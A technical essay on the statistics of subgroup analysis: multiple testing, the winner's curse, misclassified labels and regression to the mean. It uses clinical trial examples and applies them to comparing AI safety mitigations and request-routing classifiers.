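A famous warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin cut vascular deaths over five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. In their 1988 report in *The Lancet*, the investigators also divided the patients by star sign to show how misleading subgroups can be.

| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
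| Gemini or Libra | 150 (11.1%) | 147 (10.2%) |
| All other signs | 654 (9.0%) | 869 (12.1%) |

Aspirin appears to do slight harm to Geminis and Libras and a lot of good to everyone else. An interaction test on these counts gives p = 0.002, which would be convincing if the investigators had chosen the two signs in advance. But they picked this pair from 66 possible pairs because of its results. Multiplying the unrounded p-value by 66 to correct for this gives 0.12.

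Even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, we should expect one star sign to show no benefit by chance. Each sign had roughly 1,430 patients and 150 deaths, so the standard error of its log odds ratio was about 0.17. Aspirin's overall effect on that scale was −0.26 (a 23% cut in the odds of death). The least favourable of twelve results is on average 1.63 standard errors above the true value, which gives −0.26 + 1.63 × 0.17, or about zero, meaning no benefit.

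The PRAISE trial (Packer et al., 1996) tested the blood pressure drug amlodipine in 1,153 patients with severe heart failure. Overall, 39% of patients on amlodipine and 42% on placebo died or were hospitalised for a major cardiovascular event, a difference that chance could easily explain. But amlodipine cut the risk of death by 46% (p < 0.001) among the 421 patients whose heart failure did not come from coronary disease, and made no difference to deaths among the other 732. Cardiologists had good reason to take this subgroup effect seriously, because the investigators had defined the two groups in advance and randomised patients separately within each, and the interaction was significant (p = 0.004).

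They then ran PRAISE-2 in 1,654 patients of the kind who had seemed to benefit. The hazard ratio for death was 1.09 (the death rate on amlodipine divided by the rate on placebo, so anything above 1 suggests harm). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 1.29, which excludes a reduction of more than 8% and therefore the earlier 46%.

PRAISE had met most of the usual standards for a credible subgroup, so the most likely explanation is chance. When no interaction exists, about one in 250 tests still gives a p-value of 0.004 or lower, and medical researchers have run many more than 250 such tests.

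### The winner's curse

Searching also exaggerates the size of the effects it finds, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a developer compares five mitigations on one category of request, with 50 prompts for each, and all five have a true failure rate of 20%. By chance, some will fail on 12 or 13 of their 50 prompts and others on 7 or 8. The one with the fewest failures will have an observed failure rate of 13.6% on average, so the developer will underestimate its true rate by more than six percentage points.

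The table shows the average observed failure rate of the apparent winner when every mitigation really fails 20% of the time.

| Prompts per mitigation | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.8% | 13.6% | 10.1% |
| 500 | 19.0% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 19.3% | 18.9% |

These figures assume that the five results are independent. If the developer runs all five mitigations on the same prompts, hard prompts raise every failure rate and the bias is smaller. The total bias grows if the developer repeats the comparison for ten categories and adds up the apparent gains. This bias also affects tests of routers.

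Choosing the apparent winner does no harm in this example, because all five mitigations are equally good. But a developer who believes the 13.6% figure might build an unnecessary classifier for this category, or wrongly tell users that the failure rate has fallen by a third. Small samples can also lead to a bad choice when the mitigations do differ. If one of the five has a true failure rate of only 15%, it will look best in a little under half of such comparisons.

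### What simulated searches find

In a real trial nobody knows the true subgroups, so statisticians test search methods on simulated patients. León and Anderson, both at the drug company Merck, based their simulations on a German breast cancer trial. In their main test, the drug lowered the hazard for most patients (a hazard ratio of 0.66) but had no effect on the roughly one-eighth who had not reached menopause and had low levels of oestrogen receptor. They generated 500 trials of 500 patients each and searched each trial for a subgroup that the drug harmed. Any such subgroup they found was a false positive, because the simulated drug harmed none.

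The three methods tried were forest search, a regression-based method called DINA, and a causal forest. Forest search goes through a fixed list of candidate subgroups. The other two first model how the effect varies and then propose subgroups.

| | Forest search | DINA | Causal forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a false report of harm | 66% | 70% | 98% |
| Average hazard ratio as first estimated | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.57 |
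| Average hazard ratio after correction | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| True hazard ratio in the reported group (average) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Share of the reported group who belonged to the no-effect group | 30% | 24% | 22% |
| Share of the no-effect group who were in the reported group | 36% | 28% | 26% |

The false alarm rates are higher than a careful analyst should expect, because León and Anderson set loose thresholds to stress the methods. The size of the exaggeration is more informative. The first estimates overstated the hazard ratio in the no-effect group by 57% to 63%. They were even further off for the patients in the reported group, most of whom the drug actually helped. With forest search, the ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true value for those patients only 13% of the time.

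The correction repeats the selection thousands of times. Each time, the analyst gives the patients random weights, which shifts every subgroup's estimate a little, and picks the winner again. The average upward shift in the winning subgroup shows how much the selection tends to exaggerate, and the analyst subtracts it from the original estimate. This brought the average corrected estimate to within 10% of 1.00, the true value in the no-effect group, but the average was still 31% to 54% too high for the patients in the reported group. The corrected intervals contained the true value for those patients at least 98% of the time, mainly because the intervals were wide.

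León and Anderson worked out the theory for large samples. The correction removes about 71% of the exaggeration when two independent candidates are equally good, but it removes too much when one is moderately ahead. In a second set of simulations, with 1,000 patients per trial, the drug did harm the special group (a hazard ratio of 1.51). Forest search reported a subgroup in 96% of these trials, and 71% of the patients in it belonged to the harmed group. For the harmed group, the uncorrected estimate was now only 10% too high, while the corrected one was 21% too low. For the reported subgroup, the corrected estimate was within 2% of the true value, while the uncorrected one was 42% too high. The corrected estimate is therefore best read as an estimate for the subgroup the search found, which may not match the harmed group well.

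Irrelevant data made the searches worse. When León and Anderson added six columns of random numbers to the records in trials of 500 patients, false reports of harm rose from 69% to 88%, and 71% of the reported subgroups were partly defined by a random number. A developer who describes each request with hundreds of automatically generated features can expect the same problem on a larger scale.

Forest search also did not reliably distinguish menopause from age, because younger patients are less likely to have reached menopause. In the main test it combined receptor level with age more often than with menopause, and doubling the number of patients barely changed this. Similarly, a search of request logs might select prompt length when the real cause is that the requests are disguised. A rule based on length would then stop working as soon as attackers wrote shorter prompts.

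### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to choose a short list of subgroups before looking at any outcomes. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2026) quotes the statisticians Senn and Harrell, who compared choosing afterwards to writing "first past the post" on a betting slip instead of a horse's name. The developer also has to correct for the number of subgroups tested. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests has to reach 0.25% instead of 5%. The chance of any false finding falls from 64% to 5%, but a test that had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect now has only a 41% chance. Getting back to 80% takes 1.9 times as many runs. A list made in advance also can't include types of request that nobody has thought of, which often include new ways of disguising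 a harmful request.

With sample splitting, the developer can search freely for subgroups in one half of the requests and then test them on the other half. In the example of the five mitigations, the winner's failure rate on 50 fresh prompts would average 20%, which is its true rate. Halving the data reduces power from 80% to about 50%, as in the earlier example of men and women. Müller and colleagues add that if the second half fails to confirm the candidates, the analyst ends up with no subgroup. The two halves also have to contain different requests, and preferably different templates.

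Honest estimation, the version of sample splitting used in causal trees, gives an unbiased estimate for each group separately, but the largest of those estimates is still biased. The previous section's example had ten groups of requests, each with a standard error of 8 percentage points. If the two prompts worked equally well in all ten, the largest honest estimate would average about 12 points. León and Anderson make the same objection to cross-fitting, a related technique in which analysts fit a model on one part of the data and apply it to another. Cross-fitting removes a bias from the fitted model but not the bias from picking the most extreme subgroup afterwards.

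Another option is to keep all the data and shrink each subgroup's estimate towards the overall result. A standard formula multiplies the difference between the two by τ²/(τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true values across subgroups and SE is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose mitigations fail 20% of the time on average and one fails on 14% of 50 prompts. The standard error is 5.7 points. If true failure rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the developer should keep 9/(9 + 32), or 22%, of the six-point advantage, which gives an estimate of 18.7%. Shrinking reduces the average error, but it pulls the estimates for truly unusual subgroups too close to the overall result, especially when those subgroups are small. This is why the Booking.com model in the previous section was wrong about some of the smaller countries. τ is also hard to estimate from only a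 few subgroups.

A developer who can accept a few mistakes might control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, contrast it with the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false finding and is what Bonferroni controls. In the usual procedure, Benjamini-Hochberg, an analyst with 20 p-values sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on, then accepts everything up to the last p-value that passes. If the four smallest are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009 and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni gives one finding and Benjamini-Hochberg gives four.

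The drawback is that some accepted findings will be false, and the developer won't know which. Gui and colleagues point out that newer, adaptive versions, which let analysts look at part of the data while choosing subgroups, find almost nothing unless there are enough real effects. In a common version, a 10% limit means accepting at least ten subgroups or none, which is useless to a developer with six types of request. Gui and colleagues add a calibration step to reduce this problem. They designed their method for observational studies, such as comparisons of people who did and did not go to college, so part of it deals with hidden biases that randomisation would remove.

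### Guarantees that depend on a model

León and Anderson's correction is an example of selective inference, a family of methods that adjust results for how the analyst chose what to report. Müller and colleagues studied a more ambitious kind, which looks for a set of patients who *all* have an expected outcome above some threshold, rather than estimating the average effect in a subgroup. The method aims to limit the chance that the set contains any kind of patient whose expected outcome is not above the threshold.

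They compared two methods. The first fits a regression and selects the patients for whom even a cautious estimate clears the threshold. The second, isotonic subgroup selection, assumes only that the expected outcome moves in one known direction, for example that more exposure to a drug never makes side effects less likely. It starts with the patients who should be safest and tests them using the results of similar patients. If they pass, it moves on to the next safest, stopping at the first failure. The test is demanding, since with a threshold of 50% and a 10% error limit, passing takes five successes in a row or eight out of nine.

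In simulated trials of 125 to 1,000 patients, both methods stayed within the 10% limit when the regression model was correct, and the regression selected more of the patients who qualified. When the model was wrong, the regression often exceeded the limit. Omitting a single interaction was enough to cause this. In one scenario with a jagged relationship, the regression's error rate approached 100% in large samples. The isotonic method stayed within the limit in that scenario, but it generally selected smaller groups. Both methods failed when the true relationship rose and then fell.

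An error rate near 100% means that nearly every selected set included *some* patients who didn't qualify, but they made up only a tiny share of the set. That may be acceptable for ordinary patients, but it is less reassuring for requests, because attackers look for the gaps. If a classifier sends 1% of a supposedly safe region to the wrong mitigation, attackers who discover that 1% can send all their requests there. Müller and colleagues similarly point out that the small share of errors among patients can grow dramatically when the population changes, whereas a guarantee that covers every kind of patient in the set still holds. A developer who expects attacks therefore has a reason to choose the stricter guarantee, provided the assumption of a single direction is believable, which it often won't be for features such as the length or topic of a request.

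Another problem is that analysts who use a model to sort patients into subgroups usually treat the sorting as certain. Deng, Siegel and Park (2025), in *A Bayesian Likely Responder Approach for the Analysis of Randomized Controlled Trials*, use half of the treated patients to build a model of who will do well on the treatment, then estimate the treatment's effect among the remaining patients who are predicted to do well. To account for uncertainty in the sorting, they draw many plausible versions of the model, sort the patients again under each, and add the variation between versions to the ordinary uncertainty. For example, if the standard error within each version is 4 points and the estimates differ between versions with a standard deviation of 3, the total is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. In their simulations, this gave better calibrated intervals than treating the sorting as certain. The method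 doesn't fix a badly chosen subgroup. And because the model is prognostic, meaning that it predicts how well patients will do rather than how much the treatment will help them, "likely responders" are not necessarily the people who benefit most.

### A search tested on a new trial

In December 2021 the drug company Novartis invited its staff to search trial data for subgroups, then checked the results on a trial they hadn't seen. *Predicting subgroup treatment effects for a new study* (Bornkamp, Zaoli and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest. Teams received data on 2,148 patients from four trials of Cosentyx, a drug for psoriatic arthritis, including about 100 characteristics recorded for each patient before treatment. Each team had to define a subgroup in which the drug worked especially well and predict the size of the effect in a fifth trial, which had about 190 patients per arm. Twenty-two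 teams made complete submissions.

In the new trial, 20 of the 22 subgroups had a larger effect than the trial population as a whole, measured as a difference in response rates. This is much better than PRAISE would suggest, and it is the best evidence here that searching can find real subgroup effects. But the 22 results are not independent, because many teams used the same few characteristics, especially age, fatigue and a blood marker of inflammation, and Bornkamp and colleagues scored every subgroup on the same trial. When they tested for an interaction using odds ratios instead, the subgroups scored only slightly better than randomly chosen ones would.

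The predicted effects were 34% too high on average, and the errors were larger for small subgroups. The teams' 95% intervals also missed the true result more than 5% of the time. Most teams had used cross-validation, bias adjustment or similar precautions, but these didn't fully remove the winner's curse. No method clearly did better than the others. The winning team's subgroup was quite different from those of the second- and third-placed teams, and the subgroups ranged in size from 10% to 85% of the patients.

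The conditions were unusually favourable. The company chose this drug partly because earlier trials gave the teams a reasonable chance of finding a subgroup, and all five trials had the same entry criteria and very similar patients.

### The cost of missing real differences

Most of this advice makes it harder to claim a subgroup effect, and it can arguably go too far. In the earlier power calculation, 2,000 runs gave only a 29% chance of detecting a 5-point interaction. If that is one of 20 tests and the developer applies a Bonferroni correction, the chance falls to about 5%. A developer who missed the interaction would wrongly treat both input types alike, and the nonsignificant result would seem to support that decision. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that controlling false findings may not be enough for firm conclusions, and that researchers should also plan trials large enough to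 limit missed effects.

A less strict significance threshold doesn't solve this problem by itself. With 2,000 runs, an estimated difference has to reach 7 points to be significant even at the ordinary 5% level. A study this small can therefore miss a true difference of 5 points, and any significant estimate in the right direction will exaggerate it.

The standard of evidence for a subgroup finding should depend on what the developer will do with it. If two mitigations cost the same and the developer already knows the type of each request, they have little reason to insist on statistical significance. They have to use one of the mitigations anyway, and the one with the better shrunken estimate is the better choice. A higher standard makes sense when acting on the finding means building a classifier or publishing a claim about safety. But if a strict prompt seems to make a model turn away people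 in a mental health crisis, it would be reckless to wait for a p-value below 0.0025.

A developer can also avoid much of the trade-off by searching loosely and then confirming strictly on new requests. Suppose there are 20 types, and the strict prompt really makes a 5-point difference on four of them. Testing each type with 2,000 runs at a lenient 20% significance level takes 40,000 runs. On average, this keeps nearly all of the four real differences and about three false ones. Testing the seven selected types on 4,000 new runs each, with a Bonferroni correction for seven tests, takes another 28,000, for a total of 68,000. Each real difference then has an 84% chance of passing both stages, and the chance of any false finding is at most 5%. A single strict stage would take about 82,000 runs for the same result, and its estimates would be more exaggerated. The heart failure researchers followed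 the same two steps, but they needed 1,654 new patients for the second.

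## When the failure label is inferred: theory

The examples so far mostly took each request's type as known, but a deployed system has to infer it. Suppose a user claims to be making a safety poster and asks which household cleaners must never be mixed. Careful reviewers who read the whole conversation might conclude that the user wants to make a toxic gas, so the request's true type is disguised harmful. A classifier might label the same request "ordinary", which is then the predicted label. If the model explains how to make the gas, the observed failure type is harmful help. Under a stricter prompt, the model might have refused, and there would be no failure to observe. The observed failure type therefore depends on the mitigation, while the true type and the predicted label depend only on the request.

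Researchers can easily measure one kind of group and then make claims about another. Bi and colleagues separate three targets. A selected group is the particular units that an algorithm has put into a cluster, a rule-defined group is everyone whom a fixed rule would assign to the group, and a latent group is the members of a hidden class that can be inferred only indirectly from the data. Suppose a developer clusters 10,000 logged requests and finds 400 that look like disguised harmful ones. An average over those 400 describes a selected group. If the developer fixes a rule for assigning new requests to the cluster, the group becomes rule-defined, and a deployed system can act on it. "Disguised harmful requests" in general are closer to a latent group, and a result for the cluster may not hold for them. Clustering algorithms also divide up populations that contain no real groups, so a neat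 cluster is weak evidence that a type exists.

### Grouping a trial by the classifier's own label

The predicted label is a legitimate baseline feature even when it is wrong, because the classifier assigns it before the model answers. A developer can therefore run an ordinary randomised trial and group the requests by predicted label. Suppose the classifier in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.8 (it flags 80% of disguised harmful requests) and a specificity of 0.8 (it leaves 80% of ordinary requests unflagged). It then flags 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of all requests, and on average the trial gives these failure rates:

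| | Flagged (38%) | Not flagged (62%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 17.4% | 28.1% |
| Careful prompt | 28.9% | 12.9% |
| Effect of the strict prompt | −11.6 points | +15.2 points |

The rule "strict if flagged, careful otherwise" has a failure rate of 0.38 × 17.4 + 0.62 × 12.9 = 14.6%. This calculation doesn't require knowing any request's true type. The figures already include the effects of the classifier's mistakes, so the trial directly estimates the rule's failure rate in deployment on similar requests.

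A developer who groups the same trial by human labels will find effects of −30 and +20 points and expect routing to lower the failure rate to 10%. Those estimates are correct for the true types, but the deployed rule uses predicted labels, so the failure rate will be 14.6%. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (Spicker and Wallace, 2019) discusses the reverse mismatch, in which a study has only error-prone measurements but doctors later use accurate ones, and describes it as a problem of predicting across domains.

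The mismatch also affects rules that use a score. Suppose the benefit of a treatment is 1 + x, where x is a patient characteristic with an average of zero, so the treatment helps whenever x is above −1. The available test measures x with random noise whose variance is a quarter that of x. Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *When AI Generates Covariates*, prove that such noise shrinks the slope of benefit against the test result by a factor of Var(x)/(Var(x) + Var(noise)), which is 0.8 here. If x and the noise are normally distributed, the expected benefit for a patient with test result x* is 1 + 0.8x*, and the right cut-off is −1.25. A doctor who learned the cut-off of −1 from accurate measurements and applied it to noisy ones would withhold treatment from patients with results between −1.25 and −1, who would benefit on average.

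Spicker and Wallace used the same benefit formula in simulations with 1,000 patients each. Ordinary analysis of the noisy measurements gave a biased slope in all four scenarios. Replacing each measurement with a best guess of the true value largely removed the bias, as long as at least part of the model was correct. This correction is needed to estimate how the effect changes with the true characteristic. A developer who will use the same noisy score in deployment can use the diluted slope, because it describes how the effect changes with that score.

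The classifier must stay the same between the trial and deployment. Fujita and Hattori count the model, its instructions, the text it reads and any preprocessing as parts of the classifier's version, and they treat the classifier as a new variable if any of these changes. Retraining the classifier changes which requests it flags, so the old table no longer applies. But if the developers saved the requests from a trial that assigned prompts at random, they can relabel those requests with the new classifier and recalculate the table without any new runs, as long as they did not use that trial's outcomes to build the new classifier.

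Relabelling is riskier when the logs come from an old router. Suppose that router gave the strict prompt mostly to requests that the old classifier flagged. Among the requests that the new classifier flags, those that received the strict prompt are then probably more blatant than the rest. Fujita and Hattori show that comparisons within a label are generally biased when the chance of receiving a treatment is related to the expected outcome within that label. This bias may remain even if the new label predicts failures very well.

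### How wrong labels dilute an interaction

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful, here 0.24/0.38 = 63%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged requests that really are ordinary, 0.56/0.62 = 90%. Write τ₁ for the strict prompt's effect on harmful requests and τ₀ for its effect on ordinary ones. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the effect within each type, then

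effect among flagged requests = PPV × τ₁ + (1 − PPV) × τ₀

effect among unflagged requests = (1 − NPV) × τ₁ + NPV × τ₀

Subtracting one from the other gives

gap between the labels = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (τ₁ − τ₀)

In the running example the factor is 0.63 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.53, so the 50-point gap shrinks to about 27 points. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) derives the same factor for the case where a language model mislabels who received a treatment, and traces it to Aigner (1973). The same algebra applies here because both problems compare two mixed groups.

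The factor depends on how common harmful requests are, even if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.8:

| Harmful share | PPV | NPV | Effect if flagged | Effect if not flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | −20 | +10 | 30 |
| 30% | 63% | 90% | −11.6 | +15.2 | 26.7 |
| 5% | 17% | 99% | +11.3 | +19.4 | 8.0 |

When only 5% of requests are harmful, the strict prompt does more harm than good even among flagged requests, because five in six of them are ordinary. Its effects still have opposite signs for the two true types, but no longer for the two predicted labels, so the developer should use the careful prompt whatever the label.

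In Farahat's data, for example, a small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. In the tenth of postings where remote jobs were rarest, it flagged only 0.3% of the jobs that were not remote according to the employer, but these made up 10 of its 26 flags (38%). In the tenth where remote jobs were most common, only 7% of its flags were on such jobs. Farahat then read the postings and found that 86% of the apparent false positives across the whole dataset were remote according to their own text, so the mistake was usually in the employer's entry. Human labels of harmful requests can be wrong in the same way, and a developer who treats them as the truth will misjudge the classifier.

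Dilution also makes an interaction harder to detect. With 30% harmful requests, detecting the 27-point gap takes about three times as many runs as detecting the 50-point one. The increase is larger in an enrichment trial, which enrols only patients who test positive. Some breast cancer trials, for example, select patients with an imperfect test for the protein HER2. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* (Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen, 2017) gives a sample size formula for this design that uses the same PPV-weighted mixture. If a developer tested only flagged requests, the effect to detect would fall from 30 points to 11.6, and detecting it would take nearly seven times as many runs, since (30/11.6)² ≈ 6.7.

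Mislabeling usually distorts the estimated effect most in the smaller group. *Central masked adjudication of stroke diagnosis at trial entry offered no advantage* reports a simulation in which the drug GTN helped patients with strokes caused by a clot, the common type, and harmed those with strokes caused by bleeding, the rarer type. With correct diagnoses, the log odds ratio was −0.14 for clots and +0.29 for bleeding. The mildest level of misdiagnosis reduced the estimated harm to +0.25 but hardly changed the estimated benefit. Even when the diagnoses were little better than guesses, the estimated benefit only shrank to −0.11.

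If sensitivity and specificity are known, an analyst can undo the dilution, here by dividing 26.7 by 0.535 to recover 50. *Subgroup analysis of treatment effects for misclassified biomarkers with time-to-event data* (2017) applies this kind of correction to survival times. Its example is the cancer drug pazopanib, with an assumed sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 90% for the marker test. The corrected figure estimates the effect by true type. It doesn't predict how well a router will work, because the router will still make the errors that the correction adjusts for.

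### When routing beats a fixed choice

Routing and "always careful" differ only on flagged requests. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, g the number of points by which the strict prompt lowers failures on them, and l the number of points by which it raises failures on the rest. Of all requests, a share p × sensitivity are harmful and flagged, and each of these gains g on average. A share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) are ordinary but flagged, and each of these loses l. Routing is better if the total gain exceeds the total loss, which is the same as

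sensitivity / (1 − specificity) > (1 − p)l / (pg)

The left side depends on the classifier and is 0.8/0.2 = 4 here, while the right side depends on the requests and the prompts. With 30% harmful requests, the right side is (0.7 × 20)/(0.3 × 30) = 1.56, well below 4, and routing fails on 14.6% of requests against 19% for the careful prompt. With 5% harmful requests, the right side rises to 12.7, and routing with the same classifier does worse than the careful prompt, failing on 14.1% of requests against 11.5%.

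Equivalently, PPV, the share of flagged requests that are really harmful, must exceed l/(g + l), which is 20/50 or 40% in the running example. A developer can check this by reading a random sample of flagged requests.

When harmful requests are common, the strict prompt is the best fixed choice, so routing has to beat it. By the same reasoning, this requires specificity/(1 − sensitivity) to exceed pg/((1 − p)l). Together, the two conditions mean this classifier is worth using when between 14% and 73% of requests are harmful. Outside that range, using one prompt for every request does better, and in real traffic the share of harmful requests is often well below 14%.

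The developer can sometimes meet this requirement by raising the classifier's threshold. Suppose this lowers sensitivity to 0.5 but raises specificity to 0.98. The ratio is then 25, and when 5% of requests are harmful, routing fails 11.1% of the time. This is slightly better than the careful prompt's 11.5%, even though the classifier misses half of the harmful requests. Perfect labels would lower the failure rate only to 10%, so the possible gain is small.

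The answer also depends on how bad each failure is. If the developer thinks one piece of harmful help is as bad as four needless refusals, g is four times as large and the bar at 5% falls from 12.7 to 3.2. The original classifier clears this lower bar. Developers therefore need to decide how to weigh the two failures before they decide whether a classifier is accurate enough.

### Errors related to the effect

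The formulas above assume that each prompt fails as often on the harmful requests the classifier misses as on those it catches. This is often doubtful because the features that hide a request's harm from the classifier may also hide it from the model. Suppose the careful prompt fails on 35% of the harmful requests that the classifier catches and 60% of those it misses, while the strict prompt fails on 10% of both. The careful prompt still fails on 40% of all harmful requests, and sensitivity and specificity are still 0.8. But the strict prompt now reduces failures by only 25 points on the caught requests, where the system uses it, and would reduce them by 50 points on the missed ones, where it doesn't. The gap between labels falls from 27 points to 22, and routing fails on 15.8% of requests instead of 14.6%.

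Errors can also be harmless. If the careful prompt fails on 45% of the caught requests and 20% of the missed ones, the gap is 32 points and routing fails only 13.4% of the time. The break-even condition still holds in both cases if g is the average gain on the harmful requests that the classifier catches and l is the average loss on the ordinary requests that it flags. A trial grouped by predicted label includes these differences automatically, which is a strong reason to prefer it to a calculation from sensitivity and specificity.

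Farahat found errors of this kind in the LinkedIn data. The language model missed 55% of remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. It tended to miss jobs whose long postings mentioned remote work only once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too low. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, two thirds of the bias disappeared.

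A precision check, reading flagged records and counting the correct ones, would not have found this problem, because the mistakes were among the unflagged records. More data would not have helped either. In 200 resamples of the same size as the original data, the ordinary 95% confidence interval never contained the corrected value. Farahat recommends reading a sample of both flagged and unflagged records, but this can take a lot of reading, because misses are a small share of a very large number of unflagged records. In the LinkedIn audit, one unflagged posting that was read could represent 300 others.

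Attackers make the assumption even less likely to hold, because they will keep the rewordings that also succeed under the careful prompt. The missed requests may then become more dangerous while measured sensitivity hardly changes.

### Failure types seen after the answer

Observed failure types, such as "harmful help", are common in developers' logs, but they make poor subgroups for comparing mitigations because a request joins one only after a particular mitigation has failed on it. Hirji and Fagerland (2009), in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, call groups defined by something that happened after randomisation improper subgroups, a term they take from Yusuf and colleagues. As with refused requests, the requests that fail in one arm are a different mix from those that fail in the other.

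Suppose that on 100 disguised harmful requests, the careful prompt produces 30 mild failures, with a severity of 2 out of 10, and 10 serious ones, with a severity of 8. The strict prompt prevents all the mild failures but none of the serious ones. Average severity among the failures rises from 3.5 to 8, so the strict prompt looks worse, although it prevented 30 failures and caused none. Hirji and Fagerland propose giving everyone a score and comparing whole arms. If acceptable answers score zero, average severity across all 100 requests falls from 1.4 to 0.8.

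They describe a small trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, in which this mistake involved deaths. After six weeks, 2 of the 24 patients still available on the drug had severe arrhythmia, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug worked against arrhythmia. But 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo, so the drug may have appeared to work because it killed the patients most prone to arrhythmia.

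Hirji and Fagerland also constructed hypothetical trials to show how little such comparisons reveal. An analyst who looked only at the survivors could not tell two of these trials apart. In both, 50 of 100 patients died on the drug and 25 of 100 on placebo, and severe arrhythmia was as rare among survivors on the drug in one trial as in the other. In the first trial, the drug killed everyone who had severe arrhythmia at the start and had no effect on the others. In the second, it killed half of those without severe arrhythmia at the start and had no effect on those with it.

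Fujita and Hattori state the problem in potential-outcomes notation. Let Z(1) and Z(0) be the labels a request would get under the strict and careful prompts. Comparing the arms among requests labelled z estimates E[Y(1) | Z(1) = z] − E[Y(0) | Z(0) = z]. This subtracts an average over one set of requests from an average over another, so it is not the effect of the prompt on any group of requests.

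A related mistake is to adjust for something that the mitigation changes. If the strict prompt raises refusals by 40 percentage points and each refusal lowers the chance of harmful help by 0.7, the added refusals reduce harmful help by 28 points. If the prompt's total effect is a reduction of 30 points, an analysis that holds refusals constant leaves only 2 of them, and the prompt looks almost useless.

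Desai, Pieper and Mahaffey (2014), in *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, list statistical methods for patients, including principal stratification, which groups patients by what would happen to them under both treatments. These methods need strong assumptions because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by running a request many times under the careful prompt and recording how often each kind of failure occurs. This failure profile is a property of the request, so it can define a fair subgroup for a separate set of test runs. A deployed system doesn't have such a profile for a new request, but it can legitimately use failure types in two other ways.

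### Predicting the failure beforehand

One option is to train a classifier to predict, from the request alone, how the model would fail under the default prompt. The developer can then test this prediction in a randomised trial, like any other predicted label. The trial is still necessary because the prediction may be purely prognostic.

A single logged answer is a poor training label. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts on four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not get the same verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) every time. Some of this variation was noise in the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the prompt's most common verdict 92.5% of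 the time.

The errors were concentrated in borderline requests. Results were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and the most stable for requests about self-harm. A developer who trains on failure labels from single runs will therefore get the noisiest labels in the categories where the choice of mitigation is least obvious. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise warns that single-answer tests cannot estimate how often failures will occur under sustained use. Training on failure rates from repeated runs avoids much of this noise.

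### Answering, inspecting and repairing

The other option is a two-stage rule. The system drafts an answer, inspects it before the user sees it, and applies a second mitigation if the inspection finds a failure. The system can properly use the observed failure type to make this second decision because the type is known beforehand. Statisticians call this kind of sequential rule a dynamic treatment regime. A doctor follows one when she prescribes an antidepressant and then decides whether to switch based on how the patient responds.

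Spicker and Wallace explain the usual way to find the best regime. The analyst works backwards, first finding the best second step for each possible history, then choosing the first step on the assumption that the best second step will follow. Planning for the second step can change the first choice. Suppose half of all requests are harmful. The strict prompt is then the best fixed choice, failing 20% of the time against 25% for the careful prompt. Now add a checker that recognises every case of harmful help and reruns those requests with the strict prompt. If the careful prompt goes first, a harmful request fails only if both prompts fail, which happens at most 10% of the time. Ordinary requests also fail 10% of the time, so the overall failure rate is at most 10%. The careful prompt is now the better first choice, because the checker catches the harmful help it gives.

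Real checkers miss some failures and raise false alarms, and the break-even reasoning applies to them too. Inspection also adds a delay and requires generating extra answers. But a finished answer with instructions for making a toxic gas is probably easier to recognise than a cleverly worded request for them.

### Regression to the mean

Two-stage rules are easy to overrate. Suppose that, without mitigation, half of all requests fail 10% of the time and half fail 50% of the time. Then 30% of requests fail on the first try. Of these failures, 5 in 30 come from the easier requests and 25 in 30 from the harder ones. The chance that a failed request fails again is therefore (5 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.5)/30, or 43%, so a repair that only reruns the request will appear to fix 57% of failures.

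This is regression to the mean. Some requests that failed once did so by chance, and most of those do better the next time. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that very tall parents have children shorter than themselves on average. It warns that without a comparison group, people can easily mistake this effect for the success of a programme. In the example above, if 35% of failures remain after a repair, the repair accounts for the 8 points between 43% and 35%, and trying again without it would have produced the other 57 points.

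Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, made this comparison with small models that write computer programs. When a program failed its tests, the model either saw the program and the test results and tried to fix it, or got the original task again with no mention of the failure. It could retry each task up to eight times. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, repair solved 68.8% of tasks, 12.2 points more than a single attempt, but fresh attempts solved 74.9%. Models that saw their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again.

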